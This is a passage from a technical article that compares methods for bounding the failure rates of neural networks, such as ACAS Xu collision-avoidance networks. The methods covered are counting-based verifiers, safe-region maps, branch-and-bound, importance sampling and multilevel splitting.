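| 0.02 | 170 | 90% | 1.4 points | 52.99% to 56.68% | 3.69 points | 17 min |
| 0.1 | 34 | 90% | 6.7 points | 51.37% to 58.93% | 7.55 points | 4 min |
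| 1.5 | 3 | 90% | 64.6 points | 19.53% to 84.32% | 64.79 points | 18 s |
| 0.02 | 137 | 85% | 1.4 points | 53.52% to 57.01% | 3.48 points | 14 min |
| 0.1 | 27 | 85% | 6.7 points | 51.47% to 58.67% | 7.20 points | 3 min |
| 1.5 | 2 | 85% | 64.6 points | 19.56% to 84.24% | 64.67 points | 12 s |

All nine intervals contain the true rate. The measured width is almost exactly the best case at β = 1.5, about a point wider at β = 0.1, and more than twice as wide at β = 0.02.

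Each repetition takes six to seven seconds, so the computing time is roughly proportional to t. Lowering the confidence level from 99% to 85% at β = 0.02 cuts the time from 34 minutes to 14 but leaves the interval width almost unchanged. To get a narrower interval, the auditor also has to lower β, whereas with direct sampling a lower confidence level is enough to narrow the interval from the same sample. With 350 repetitions and 85% confidence per bound, β could be as low as 0.0078, which gives a best-case width of 0.54 points.

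Each row of the table is a single interval from a random procedure, so small differences between rows mean little. For example, the 90% interval at β = 0.02 is wider than the 99% one, presumably by chance. Repeated runs would show how much the widths vary, but other researchers may have to write the program themselves. In November 2025, GitHub user lmarza's collection of these verification tools, *ProbVerNet*, still listed the code for reproducing the CountingProVe results as "coming soon".

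### Uneven cuts

About half of the gap between the best case and the measurements comes from cuts that don't divide the failures, or the safe inputs, exactly in half. If the program finds the median from m random points, the split is typically off by a relative error of about 1/√m. Over s cuts these errors accumulate to about √(s/m), which is 0.34% for 17 cuts and 1.5 million points. The program reports the smallest of 350 results, which is typically about 2.9 standard deviations below the average, so each bound falls by a further 1%. This raises the predicted width from 1.4 to about 2.4 points, compared with the measured 3.37.

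Marzari and colleagues also varied m on the same network, with β = 0.02 and t = 350.

| Samples per median (m) | Measured interval | Width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 52.59% to 66.36% | 13.8 points | 13 min |
| 1 million | 51.45% to 57.20% | 5.74 points | 24 min |
| 1.5 million | 54.13% to 57.50% | 3.37 points | 34 min |
| 3 million | 53.41% to 56.63% | 3.21 points | 40 min |
| 5 million | 54.17% to 56.42% | 2.24 points | 60 min |

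More samples generally gave narrower intervals, as the calculation predicts, but the interval in the first row is far wider than the formula's figure of about 3 points for 500,000 samples. Nearly all of the extra width is on the upper side, since the lower bound in that row is closer to the true rate than the one from a million samples. The program keeps only the minimum of the 350 repetitions that counted safe inputs, so at least one of them must have come out much too low.

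Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter (2012), in *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality*, discuss this weakness in a related problem, estimating the probability of a set of observations in a model of many linked random variables. Unless the results vary very little, the minimum tends to fall with more repetitions. One of their remedies is to average several results before taking the minimum. The average varies less than a single result and has the same expected value, so the Markov proof still works. For CountingProVe, however, averaging ten results at a time would take ten times as long for the same β and t.

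Marzari and colleagues report that making more cuts before the exact count slightly narrows the interval. On the two-input network, going from 17 to 22 cuts narrowed it from 3.37 to 3.26 points and raised the time from 34 to 50 minutes. In theory, extra cuts should widen the interval a little because each one adds some unevenness, so this small improvement may well be due to chance.

The spacing of the grid to which the program rounds inputs has a larger effect. On property φ2 for ACAS Xu, rounding to one decimal place gave an average interval width of 64.8 points in about 213 minutes. Three decimal places, the standard setting, gave 2.83 points in 242 minutes, and five gave 2.2 points in 315 minutes. A coarse grid therefore saves little time and makes the interval much wider. Using a grid also slightly changes the quantity being estimated, because the exact count covers only the inputs on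 the grid.

### The upper bound for a network that never fails

Even for a network with no failures, the best upper bound the program can achieve on average is 1 − 2^(−β), or 1.4% at β = 0.02.

Marzari and colleagues ran such a test but did not draw this conclusion. Under property φ3, the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The property holds for all the networks they tested. For the first five, CountingProVe gave lower bounds of zero and upper bounds of 2.26%, 2.88%, 2.30%, 2.47% and 2.48%, taking about 215 minutes per network. Marzari and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the bounds are correct. The bounds are correct, but they are also close to what the formulas predict for any perfectly safe network. With 45 cuts and 3 million samples per median, the spread between repetitions is 0.39% and the expected upper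 bound is about 2.5%, while the five measured upper bounds average 2.48%.

The same spread suggests that the stated confidence is extremely cautious here. The factor 2^(−β) lowers each result by 1.4%, or about 3.6 standard deviations, so a single repetition would come out too high only about once in 5,000 times, and all 350 would practically never do so. The proof can't use this because it assumes nothing about how even the cuts are. The interval is much wider than 99% coverage requires, so the missing correction for two bounds is unlikely to matter in practice, but it does change the confidence level an auditor can honestly state.

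There is an exact link between the best case and the zero-failure rule. If U is the best-case upper bound for a safe network, then 2^(−β) = 1 − U. Substituting this into the error probability 2^(−βt) gives the condition

(1 − U)^t ≤ δ.

This is the zero-failure rule with t in place of the number of runs n. At best, one repetition of CountingProVe lowers the upper bound for a safe network as much as one ordinary run without a failure. In the φ3 tests, each repetition took about 37 seconds, including the matching one for the lower bound, while a run of the network takes microseconds. With uneven cuts, a repetition lowers the bound less than a run does. CountingProVe used 350 repetitions to reach an upper bound of 2.48%, while about 190 runs without a failure would give the same bound at the same confidence.

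The next table gives the number of repetitions needed for 99% confidence in the whole interval. It assumes perfectly even cuts and about 41.5 seconds per repetition, the average in the φ2 tests. The last column gives the number of direct samples needed, by the normal planning formula, for the same width and confidence if the true failure rate is 2%.

| Best-case width | β | Repetitions | CountingProVe time | Direct samples |
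|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.029 | 263 | 3.0 hours | 1,300 |
| 1.4 points | 0.02 | 383 | 4.4 hours | 2,700 |
| 1 point | 0.0145 | 528 | 6.1 hours | 5,200 |
| 0.1 points | 0.00144 | 5,296 | 61 hours | 520,000 |

At 10 microseconds per run, even the 520,000 direct samples take about five seconds. CountingProVe scales better in principle, because halving the interval width doubles its repetitions but quadruples the direct samples needed. But at these speeds, it would become faster than direct sampling only at widths where both methods take about 300 years. CountingProVe also can't achieve the width in the 0.1-point row with 3 million samples per median, because uneven cuts alone would keep the upper bound for a safe network at about 1.5%. Removing most of that error would take several hundred million samples for every cut.

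### What the intervals can decide

For φ2, Marzari and colleagues published intervals for 34 ACAS Xu networks, with an average width of 2.83 percentage points and an average computing time of 242 minutes. An auditor who accepts a failure rate of at most 1% would reject 19 of these networks, because their lower bounds are above 1%. The other 15 would remain undecided, and none would pass, because the lowest of the 34 upper bounds is 2.50%. Computing all 34 intervals would take about 137 hours.

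The lower bounds are more useful than the upper ones, but they get worse when failures are rare. They are about a tenth too low for networks 4.3 and 5.8, but a third too low for network 4.9, which fails much less often. When few inputs fail, the program has few points for finding each median, so its cuts are less even. If it finds no failures in a part, it cuts that part at random. The lower bound is then zero if even one repetition ends in a part without failures.

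*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found that CountingProVe gave good estimates when failures were common but poor ones when the failure rate was about 1% or less. The researchers therefore used it for a first estimate and ran a complete formal analysis whenever that estimate was below 1%.

### Comparison with direct sampling

CountingProVe uses ordinary random samples to find its medians, but an auditor could compute a confidence interval directly from such samples. At a failure rate of 55.22%, 1.5 million direct samples give a 99% interval about 0.21 percentage points wide, a sixteenth of the width that CountingProVe achieved with 1.5 million samples for each median. At 10 microseconds each, the direct runs take 15 seconds, compared with 34 minutes for CountingProVe. For a network with a failure rate of 3%, 3 million direct samples give an interval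 about 0.05 points wide. CountingProVe's interval for ACAS Xu network 2.7, with the same number of samples per median, was 2.87 points wide. If none of the 3 million direct samples fail, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.00015%.

These results are calculated, not measured, but they rely only on the standard formulas and the assumption that inputs are easy to draw at random, which is safe here because the inputs are uniformly distributed in a box.

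In their paper on the faster exact counter, Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that sampling methods are faster by orders of magnitude, but they describe the bounds from sampling as slightly less precise and warn that sampling can miss very low failure rates. For the networks above, direct sampling is both faster and more precise than CountingProVe. The paper's example of a missed rate is the small network on which a million samples contained no failures, while the exact counter found a failure rate of 0.00012%. Those samples still give a 99% upper bound of 0.00046%, about four times the true rate. CountingProVe at β = 0.02 would give an expected upper bound of at least 1.4%, more than 10,000 times the true rate.

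### What the verifier adds

CountingProVe's guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the samples. They only determine where the cuts go, and the bound holds for any cuts as long as the side is chosen at random. This is valuable when counting solutions to logical formulas. Gomes and colleagues wanted to count solutions too rare to find by guessing, and they explain that drawing a fair random sample of the solutions is itself very hard. If the bound for their circuit formula is close to the true count, a random assignment of values would satisfy it less than once in 10^1200 attempts. Most network audits don't have this difficulty, because direct sampling can easily find failures that occur a few per cent of the time.

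The verifier also removes sampling error within the final part, but in the smaller experiments this part was tiny. Two inputs rounded to three decimal places give about a million possible combinations, and 17 random cuts leave about eight of them on average. An auditor could have run the network on those eight, or on the whole million in about ten seconds. With five inputs between 0 and 1, 45 cuts leave an average of about 29 combinations. On the ten-input network, the same number of cuts leaves about 3 × 10^16, so the verifier has much more to check. CountingProVe gave an interval of 74.25% to 77.23% for that network in 300 minutes. This is a respectable result for a formal method, but a failure rate near 75% is also very easy to measure by sampling.

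Restricting the verifier to a small part of the input space makes its work feasible. Marzari and colleagues ran CountingProVe on one of the five-input networks that the first exact counter couldn't finish. They used the same verifier as that counter, but only on the final parts, and got an interval of 92.42% to 96.22% in 185 minutes. Two other verifiers gave the same interval from the same random choices, as they should, and the fastest took 150 minutes.

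A better exact counter shortens the process further, because it can handle larger parts and so needs fewer cuts. With the graphics-processor version, the average time for a lower bound on the three ACAS Xu networks fell by about 61%, and for network 5.8 it fell from 2 hours 10 minutes to 51 minutes. The reduction was similar for networks that steer a robot by laser scans. On the largest of these, with 13 inputs, the faster version returned a lower bound of 21.24% after an hour and a half, while the exact count of 22.13% took 5 hours 41 minutes. The better counter does not change the relation between β and the best-case width.

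For a very safe network, the verifier is far more useful on its own. CountingProVe spent 245 minutes on ACAS Xu network 3.3 and reported a φ2 failure rate between 0% and 2.54%. α,β-CROWN took 74 seconds to prove that this network has no φ2 failures, and it proved the same for one other network.

Later methods track the entire region instead of one randomly chosen part. On network 4.3, the bounds of Boetius and colleagues, which hold with certainty, were 1.65 points apart after one minute on an ordinary processor, while CountingProVe's interval was 2.31 points wide after four hours.

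## Dividing the whole input space into safe and unsafe regions

A failure rate measures how often a network fails, but not where. Several methods divide the whole input region into boxes and label each one safe, unsafe or undecided, which gives the auditor a map as well as bounds on the rate. The methods differ in the evidence they use to label a box safe, which can be a random sample with no failures, a proof or a mixture of the two.

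### ε-ProVe: a clean sample from every box

The sampling version is an algorithm called ε-ProVe, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, introduced. It starts with the whole input region as a single box:

1. The program draws n random inputs from the box and runs the network on them.
2. If none fail, it labels the box safe. If all fail, it labels the box unsafe.
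3. If only some fail, it cuts the box in two and tests both parts.
4. It stops cutting when a box becomes too small, and leaves that box undecided.

The two tolerance parameters are ε, the shortest side a box may have, and R, the share of a "safe" box that has to be safe. A smaller ε leaves fewer inputs undecided but increases computing time.

The guarantee comes from work on tolerance limits that the statistician S. S. Wilks published in 1942. A tolerance limit is a value, calculated from a sample, that at least a stated share of the population lies above or below. Suppose the network has one output, which is negative when the property fails. (An extra unit at the end can produce such an output.) Take the inputs in the box with the lowest outputs, making up a share 1 − R of the box. One random input misses this group with probability R, and n inputs all miss it with probability R^n. Otherwise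 the lowest sampled output comes from this group, and at least a share R of the box has outputs that are as high or higher. So if the lowest sampled output is not negative, the auditor can state with confidence

1 − R^n

that at least a share R of the box is safe. For a yes-or-no property this is the zero-failure rule again, with 1 − R as the threshold.

A map with m boxes needs all m statements to be true together. The samples in different boxes are independent, so the joint confidence is (1 − R^n)^m. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives the number of samples per box:

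n ≥ ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)) / ln R.

The table shows the result for an overall confidence level of 99.9%.

| Failures allowed inside a safe box (1 − R) | n for 1 box | n for 100 boxes | n for 10,000 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,379 | 2,297 | 3,216 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 11,507 | 16,110 |
| 0.01% | 69,075 | 115,119 | 161,168 |

Marzari and colleagues chose R = 99.5%. They say 3,250 samples per box are enough for up to 10,000 boxes, and they used 3,500 in their experiments. Going from one box to 10,000 multiplies the samples needed per box by only 2.3, but cutting the allowed fraction of failures by a factor of 50 multiplies them by 50.

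The proof counts only the boxes that end up with a label. Strictly, m should include every box the program tests, because a box it splits could also have produced a clean sample by luck. With 3,500 samples per box, the error probability stays below 0.1% for up to about 41,600 tests. The ACAS Xu experiments probably stayed well within that limit, since even the longest had time for only about 13,000 tests at the speed of direct sampling. But the program could cut a box up to 18 times, which allows about 524,000 tests. In that worst case, the guaranteed confidence is 98.7%.

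### The failures inside a safe box

At R = 99.5%, up to 0.5% of the inputs in every "safe" box may fail. If the safe boxes cover a share S of the input region, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

(1 − S) + S × (1 − R).

For ACAS Xu network 2.1 and property φ2, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe boxes that cover 97.47% of the region. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3.02%, made up of 2.53% for the rest of the region and 0.49% for unseen failures inside the boxes. Published comparisons leave out the allowance for unseen failures, and this omission matters most for very safe networks. On network 3.3, the first 3,500 samples contained no failures, so the program labelled the entire region safe and stopped after 0.4 seconds. This network has no φ2 failures, but the sample alone supports only an upper bound of 0.2% at 99.9% confidence. A network that fails on one in 100,000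 inputs would get the same label about 97% of the time.

In practice the safe boxes can be much cleaner than the guarantee requires. Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 safe boxes of a small two-input network and found failures in only two, at rates of 0.031% and 0.049%. (They give the permitted rate as 0.05%, but 1 − R is 0.5%.)

An auditor who needs a stricter limit can lower 1 − R to 0.01%, which takes about 160,000 samples per box, or roughly 400 million for the safe boxes of network 2.1. If the limit only has to hold for the safe boxes taken together, far fewer samples are enough. Once the map is finished, the auditor draws 69,075 new samples from the whole safe area. If none fails, then by the zero-failure rule the failure rate there is at most 0.01% at 99.9% confidence, though the rate in any one small box could still be much higher.

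The paper also guarantees that the program will find a minimum share of the truly safe area. If that area can be divided into boxes with sides of at least k × ε, the program finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, where d is the number of inputs. But the theorem requires 1 − R to be smaller than ε^d, with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1. At the published settings for ACAS Xu, with five inputs and R = 99.5%, ε must therefore be above 0.347. The guaranteed share is above zero only if k is at least 3, and the boxes would then be longer than the input region, so the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings. The upper bound on the failure rate doesn't depend on this guarantee.

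### One million direct samples

Marzari and colleagues compared their safe areas with exact counts on small networks and with a million direct samples on larger ones. They ran ε-ProVe on an Apple M2 computer.

| Network | Inputs | Safe area found by ε-ProVe | Time | Safe share by the other method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact) | 234 min |
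| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (sampled) | 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 4.9 | 5 | 99.62% | 4.3 s | 99.85% (sampled) | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (sampled) | 0.6 s |

They report that ε-ProVe underestimates the safe share by 1.27% on average, which they describe as tight. It looks less tight when compared with the failure rate. Direct sampling puts the failure rate of network 2.1 at 0.75%, with an exact 99.9% interval of 0.72% to 0.78%. The upper bound from ε-ProVe is 3.02%, about four times the estimated rate, and took 45 times as long to compute as direct sampling. An auditor who wants only the failure rate has no reason to use ε-ProVe on a network like this.

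Most of the gap consists of small boxes along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, so where the program cuts makes a large difference. The 26.9-second run used a rule that picks the variable and cutting point that best separate the failing samples from the safe ones. When the program chose the variable at random, dividing the inputs of network 2.1 took between four and five minutes and produced more than 22,000 safe boxes.

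### Proving each box safe

Boetius and colleagues also cut the input region into boxes, but label a box safe or unsafe only after proving that the label is correct. Their algorithm, ProbabilityBounds, uses bound propagation, a standard technique in formal verifiers. It takes the range of each input in the box and computes lower and upper bounds on every unit's output, layer by layer. If the final range contains only safe outputs, the network cannot fail on any input in the box.

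These ranges are always valid but often too wide, because the simplest version treats the units as if they varied independently. CROWN, the version in ProbabilityBounds, tracks some of the dependence by enclosing each unit's output between straight lines, which is called a relaxation. For example, if a unit's sum x lies between −3 and 2, its output lies between 0 and 0.4x + 1.2. Smaller boxes have narrower ranges, so cutting a box makes the relaxation more accurate. Combining cutting with bounding is called branch and bound.

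In each round, the program takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability, calculates their ranges and cuts those that remain undecided. At any moment,

- the lower bound is the total probability of the boxes proved unsafe
- the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the boxes proved safe.

The interval width equals the total probability of the undecided boxes. Because the method has no δ and draws no sample, the only way to narrow the interval is to run the method for longer. The auditor can check the interval during the run and stop once it is narrow enough, without correcting for the repeated checks. The input distribution need not be uniform, as long as the probability of a box is easy to calculate.

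The next table gives results for φ2. The exact rates come from ProVe_SLR, a counting tool by Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli that runs on graphics processors. It splits the input space and proves regions safe or unsafe in a similar way, but runs until the count is complete.

| Result | Network 4.3 | Network 4.9 | Network 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain bounds after 10 s | 0.17%–2.92% | 0.00%–3.31% | 0.90%–4.13% |
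| Certain bounds after 1 min | 0.61%–2.26% | 0.00%–1.55% | 1.55%–3.10% |
| Certain bounds after 1 hour | 1.12%–1.75% | 0.08%–0.29% | 1.97%–2.57% |
| ε-ProVe upper bound (time) | 3.61% (65 s) | 0.73% (20 s) | 4.52% (57 s) |
| Exact rate (time) | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

The times come from different machines. Boetius and colleagues ran their own algorithm and ε-ProVe on a desktop with a four-core processor from 2013 and no graphics processor. The times for ProVe_SLR, the exact counter, are the published ones, measured on a 14-core processor from 2022 with a modern graphics card. Because the exact counter had better hardware, the advantage over it of bounds that hold with certainty is probably larger than the table shows.

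The comparison with ε-ProVe is closer. Across all 36 networks to which φ2 applies, Boetius and colleagues found that their certain upper bound was lower and available sooner in 13 cases. ε-ProVe did better in the other 23, but its figures leave out the failures that may remain inside safe boxes. Adding the missing 0.5% would change the result in favour of the certain bounds for at least three more networks (2.2, 4.4 and 4.6). The results from ε-ProVe also vary a good deal, so an auditor shouldn't give much weight to a difference of one percentage point on one network. For network 4.3, a second table in the same paper gives an upper bound of 2.43% after 41 seconds, and the original ε-ProVe experiments imply 2.62% after 18.9 seconds.

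### Is certainty worth the time?

Boetius and colleagues argue that bounds that hold with certainty are preferable to confidence intervals in high-risk applications. On ACAS Xu, such bounds take much longer to compute. A million direct samples take ten seconds at 10 microseconds each, and for network 4.3 they would typically give a 99.9% confidence interval of about 1.39% to 1.47%. This is less than an eighth of the width of the certain interval after an hour of computation. Lowering the error probability to one in a billion widens the interval from the same sample only slightly, to roughly 1.36% to 1.50%.

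The proof that the bounds are certain assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and Boetius and colleagues say that their program doesn't account for this. They also prove that the bounds eventually converge to the true rate, but only for some rules for choosing the next cut, which don't include the rule that worked best in their experiments. The choice of rule affects how soon the interval narrows, but not whether it is valid.

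An ordinary verifier is a better choice for proving that a network never fails. α,β-CROWN proved network 3.3 safe in 74 seconds, while ProbabilityBounds still had an upper bound of 0.84% after a minute.

### The effect of more inputs

The time needed for certain bounds depends heavily on the number of inputs, d. After a while, the undecided boxes form a thin layer along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Making these boxes half as wide halves the thickness of the layer, but covering the boundary then takes 2^(d − 1) times as many boxes. If every box takes about the same time,

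interval width ∝ T^(−1/(d − 1)),

where T is the computing time. With five inputs, halving the width takes 16 times as long. This rough rule fits network 4.3 well: between ten seconds and an hour it predicts an interval 4.4 times narrower, which matches the measurements. On network 4.9 the interval narrowed much faster, presumably because its failures occupy a small area and the program spent the early part of the hour clearing large safe boxes elsewhere.

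By this rule, with 22 inputs, each halving of the interval's width would multiply branch and bound's computing time by about two million. Direct sampling takes four times as long to halve the width, whatever the number of inputs, so branch and bound narrows its interval faster than sampling only with one or two inputs.

Real problems can be easier than the rule suggests if only a few inputs matter, or harder if the boundary is complicated. Boetius and colleagues tested their full algorithm, PV, on networks that predict income from census data, to check whether the networks treat men and women similarly. PV took less than 30 minutes for each problem with up to seven input variables, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. Trying every combination was faster with up to three variables. With four variables, PV took similar times on networks of 10 to 10,000 units, but the researchers warn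 that the larger networks had no advantage on this task and may not have learned anything more complicated.

ε-ProVe has the same difficulty with boundaries, since it also works with boxes. On the 22-input robot networks it still finished in about a minute, because it stops after 18 cuts. With 18 cuts, a box can't have been cut even once along each of its 22 sides.

### Splitting on units instead of inputs

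Cutting up the input region is impractical when a network has hundreds of inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the problem inside the network instead. Each unit's output is linear in its input sum on either side of zero, so the program picks a unit whose sum could have either sign and creates one case for each sign. Once every unit's sum has a fixed sign in a case, the whole network is a linear function there and the bounds for that case are exact.

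Each piece is now the set of inputs that satisfies a list of inequalities. It is no longer a box, and its probability usually has no simple formula. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated each probability from 100,000 random inputs. The proof about the network's output on each piece is still certain, but the piece's probability is now a statistical estimate.

The experiments tested whether a network still gives the right answer on at least 95% of slightly noisy inputs, with a limit of two minutes per problem. The table compares PV with the better of the method's two versions, both run on the same computer.

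| Benchmark | Inputs | Solved by PV | Solved by BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| safenlp | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter (handwritten digits) | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| cifar100 (photos) | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting on units clearly helps when there are many inputs, but the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The target was 99.99% confidence in each answer, calculated with Bernstein's inequality. The program kept running while an answer was below the target, but counted it as a success anyway if time ran out. More than 99.5% of answers reached the target. The calculation uses estimated variances where the inequality requires the true ones. It also does not account for the program comparing its estimates with the threshold after every split, so the problem of repeated checks applies here too.

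Splitting the input space into more cases tightens the bounds on the network, but it also makes the estimate of the total probability noisier, because each case has its own sample and the errors add up. Wang and Tsiotras don't discuss this further drawback. For a threshold of 95%, their formula requires the estimate to exceed the threshold by about 0.3 percentage points with a single case and about 1.3 points with many small cases.

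The method also needs a bounded input region, so they restrict the noise to a ball that contains 99.7% of its probability. The excluded 0.3% hardly matters when up to 5% of inputs may fail, but it would be three times the limit if only 0.1% could fail.

Because the answer is statistical anyway, direct sampling is the natural comparison. By the zero-failure rule, 180 runs without a failure show with 99.99% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, however many inputs the network has. Wang and Tsiotras got the correct answers from a sampling tool when they checked their program on toy networks. Splitting on units would have an advantage if the probabilities of the cases could be calculated exactly, because the result would then be certain. Such calculations exist for normally distributed noise, but Wang and Tsiotras found them too slow with many inputs.

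Sampling can also be used one step earlier, in the relaxation. Bound propagation needs a range for every unit, and in deep networks the proven ranges become very wide. A statistically tightened relaxation instead uses the lowest and highest values in a random sample. These narrower ranges can be enough to classify a box as safe or unsafe without splitting it further, but the proof covers only inputs for which every unit stays inside its sampled range. Wilks's result limits the share of inputs beyond each end of a range. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units and so 600 ends. If each end excludes up to 0.01% of inputs, simply adding these shares means that up to 6% of inputs may fall outside the proof. A better analysis can reduce this figure, but the result still applies only to most inputs in the box.

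### What an auditor can do with a map

As a next step, Marzari and colleagues suggest using the unsafe boxes to retrain a network where it fails. A list of failing samples also helps, but a box shows how far the problem extends.

The safe boxes can serve as an operating limit. A drone could use the network inside them and hand over to a simpler controller elsewhere. With the ε-ProVe map of network 2.1, it would hand over on 2.53% of inputs, if inputs are uniformly distributed. The network fails on only about 0.75%, so at least 70% of these handovers would be unnecessary. Failures inside the safe boxes could still make up as much as 0.49% of all inputs, compared with 0.75% without any operating limit. Proven boxes contain no failures, so this is the use for which certainty is most clearly worth the computing time.

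A proven map also remains valid when the input distribution changes. If new flight records show that real encounters cluster in one corner of the region, the auditor can add up the probabilities of the same boxes under the new distribution and get new proven bounds without running the network again. The interval may be wider if many encounters fall in undecided boxes. A sampled map doesn't transfer this way, because it guarantees only that at most 0.5% of the volume of a safe box fails, and under the new distribution that small part could contain most of the box's encounters. The auditor would have to draw samples from the new distribution, as with an ordinary estimate of the failure rate.

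## Estimating rates too small to sample directly

Direct sampling is impractical for very small failure rates because measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 10% takes 384 billion runs. Two methods from early 1950s particle physics need far fewer runs. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the change. Multilevel splitting approaches failure through a series of less rare events. Both methods can produce a narrow interval around an estimate that is far too low, with no sign of the error in the results.

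### Importance sampling

The auditor replaces the input distribution D with another distribution, Q, and then works as follows:

1. Draw n inputs from Q and run the network on each.
2. Give each input a weight w, which is its probability density under D divided by its density under Q.
3. Add up the weights of the failing inputs and divide by n.

If Q makes an input a thousand times more likely, that input counts as only a thousandth of a failure. The expected result is therefore exactly p, as long as Q can produce every failing input. The variance of the estimate is

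(M − p²) / n,

where M is the average under Q of a quantity that equals w² for failing inputs and zero for safe ones. If Q is the same as D, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the variance of direct sampling, p(1 − p)/n. The ideal Q would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to their probability under D. Every weight would then equal p and the variance would be zero, but nobody can calculate these weights without already knowing p.

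Suppose the input is a single number with a standard normal distribution, and the network fails whenever the input exceeds 4.753, which happens once in a million draws. If the auditor draws from a normal distribution centred on 4.753 instead, half of the runs fail. A 95% interval of ±23% then takes about 390 runs, compared with 72 million under direct sampling.

This advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows, because the weight is a product with one factor for each input. Suppose the network has 784 inputs, only one of which affects failure, and Q's variance is 10% too large for each of the others. The same interval then takes about 12,000 runs. With 3,072 inputs, as in a small colour photo, it takes about 160 million, more than twice as many as direct sampling.

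Most of the work therefore goes into choosing Q. When D is normal, a good Q is a mixture with one component centred on the most likely failing input in each failure region. Bai, Huang and colleagues, in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, study this approach for failure regions that a neural network defines. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, instead use adversarial attacks to help choose Q. These attacks search near a given input for one that the network gets wrong. They report accurate estimates on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photos). They acknowledge that the method depends on the attack working and that it can't handle inputs as large as the photos in ImageNet.

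### Multilevel splitting

Splitting needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to failing and is positive when the network fails. For an image classifier, this can be the highest output for a wrong label minus the output for the right one. The auditor then writes the failure rate as a product:

p = P(score > L1) × P(score > L2, given score > L1) × … × P(score > 0, given score > the last level).

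A factor of 10% is easy to estimate, and six such factors multiply to one in a million. Drawing inputs that are already above a given level is the difficult part.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use a version that raises the level in very small steps:

1. Draw N inputs, called particles, from D and calculate their scores.
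2. Remove the particle with the lowest score and make that score the new level.
3. Copy one of the other particles at random, then change the copy t times by small random amounts, undoing any change that takes its score down to the level or below. This sequence of changes is a Markov chain, and each step takes one run of the network.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every particle has a positive score. After J replacements, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)^J.

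Each replacement removes about a share 1/N of the remaining probability. If the chains are long enough to make every copy an independent draw from the inputs above the level, J follows a Poisson distribution with mean −N × ln p. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, and ln of the estimate is about −J/N, so

relative error ≈ √(−ln p / N).

With p = 0.000001 and 1,000 particles, the mean number of replacements is 13,816 and its standard deviation is 118. The estimate's relative error is 11.8%, which gives a 95% interval of about ±23%. This corresponds to a variance of p² × ln(1/p) / N, which *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives as the lowest that splitting can achieve for large N.

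The computing time for splitting depends on the chain length t, which is the number of steps for each replacement. In the example, a 95% interval of ±23% takes 1.4 million runs with t = 100 and 13.8 million with t = 1,000, compared with 72 million for direct sampling. In general, splitting needs t × p × (ln p)² times as many runs as direct sampling for the same precision. The table shows the number of runs for this interval width.

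| Failure rate | Direct sampling | Splitting, 100-step chains | Splitting, 1,000-step chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 72,000 | 345,000 | 3.5 million |
| 0.0001 | 724,000 | 614,000 | 6.1 million |
| 10^-6 | 72 million | 1.4 million | 13.8 million |
| 10^-9 | 72 billion | 3.1 million | 31 million |
| 10^-12 | 72 trillion | 5.5 million | 55 million |

With 1,000-step chains, direct sampling needs fewer runs than splitting for any rate above about one in 140,000. It is also much easier to spread over many processors, because this version of splitting replaces one particle at a time.

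### Particles set the width, and chain length decides whether it is valid

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many particles, N, and therefore four times as many runs. Doubling the chain length, t, doubles the computing time, but t doesn't appear in the formula for the relative error, because the formula assumes that the chains are already long enough.

If the random walks that move the copies are too short, each copy stays close to the particle it came from. After many replacements, most of the particles descend from a few ancestors, and 1,000 of them may carry only as much information as a handful of independent ones. The particles also tend to miss the easier routes to a high score. The lowest score then rises slowly, so the program makes more replacements than it should, and each extra replacement lowers the estimate. Adding particles does not necessarily remove this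 error, and may only narrow the stated interval around the wrong value.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) provide the clearest measurements in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*. They added random noise to a handwritten digit that a small network had classified correctly, and estimated how often the noise changed the network's answer. The reference value for this rate was 2.7 × 10^-16. With short chains, an older splitting method gave estimates that were far too low. The estimates rose steadily as the chains got longer, but reached the reference value only at about 500 steps. On a network for full-size photos (ResNet18), where the reference value was about one in 90 million, the same method returned zero even with long chains and many particles.

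Unlike a zero from direct sampling, a zero from splitting gives no upper bound on the failure rate unless the auditor knows that the chains are long enough. The auditor can check this by doubling the chain length t and repeating the estimate until it stops rising. This detects chains that are somewhat too short, but not a failure region that none of the chains can reach.

### What splitting achieved on neural networks

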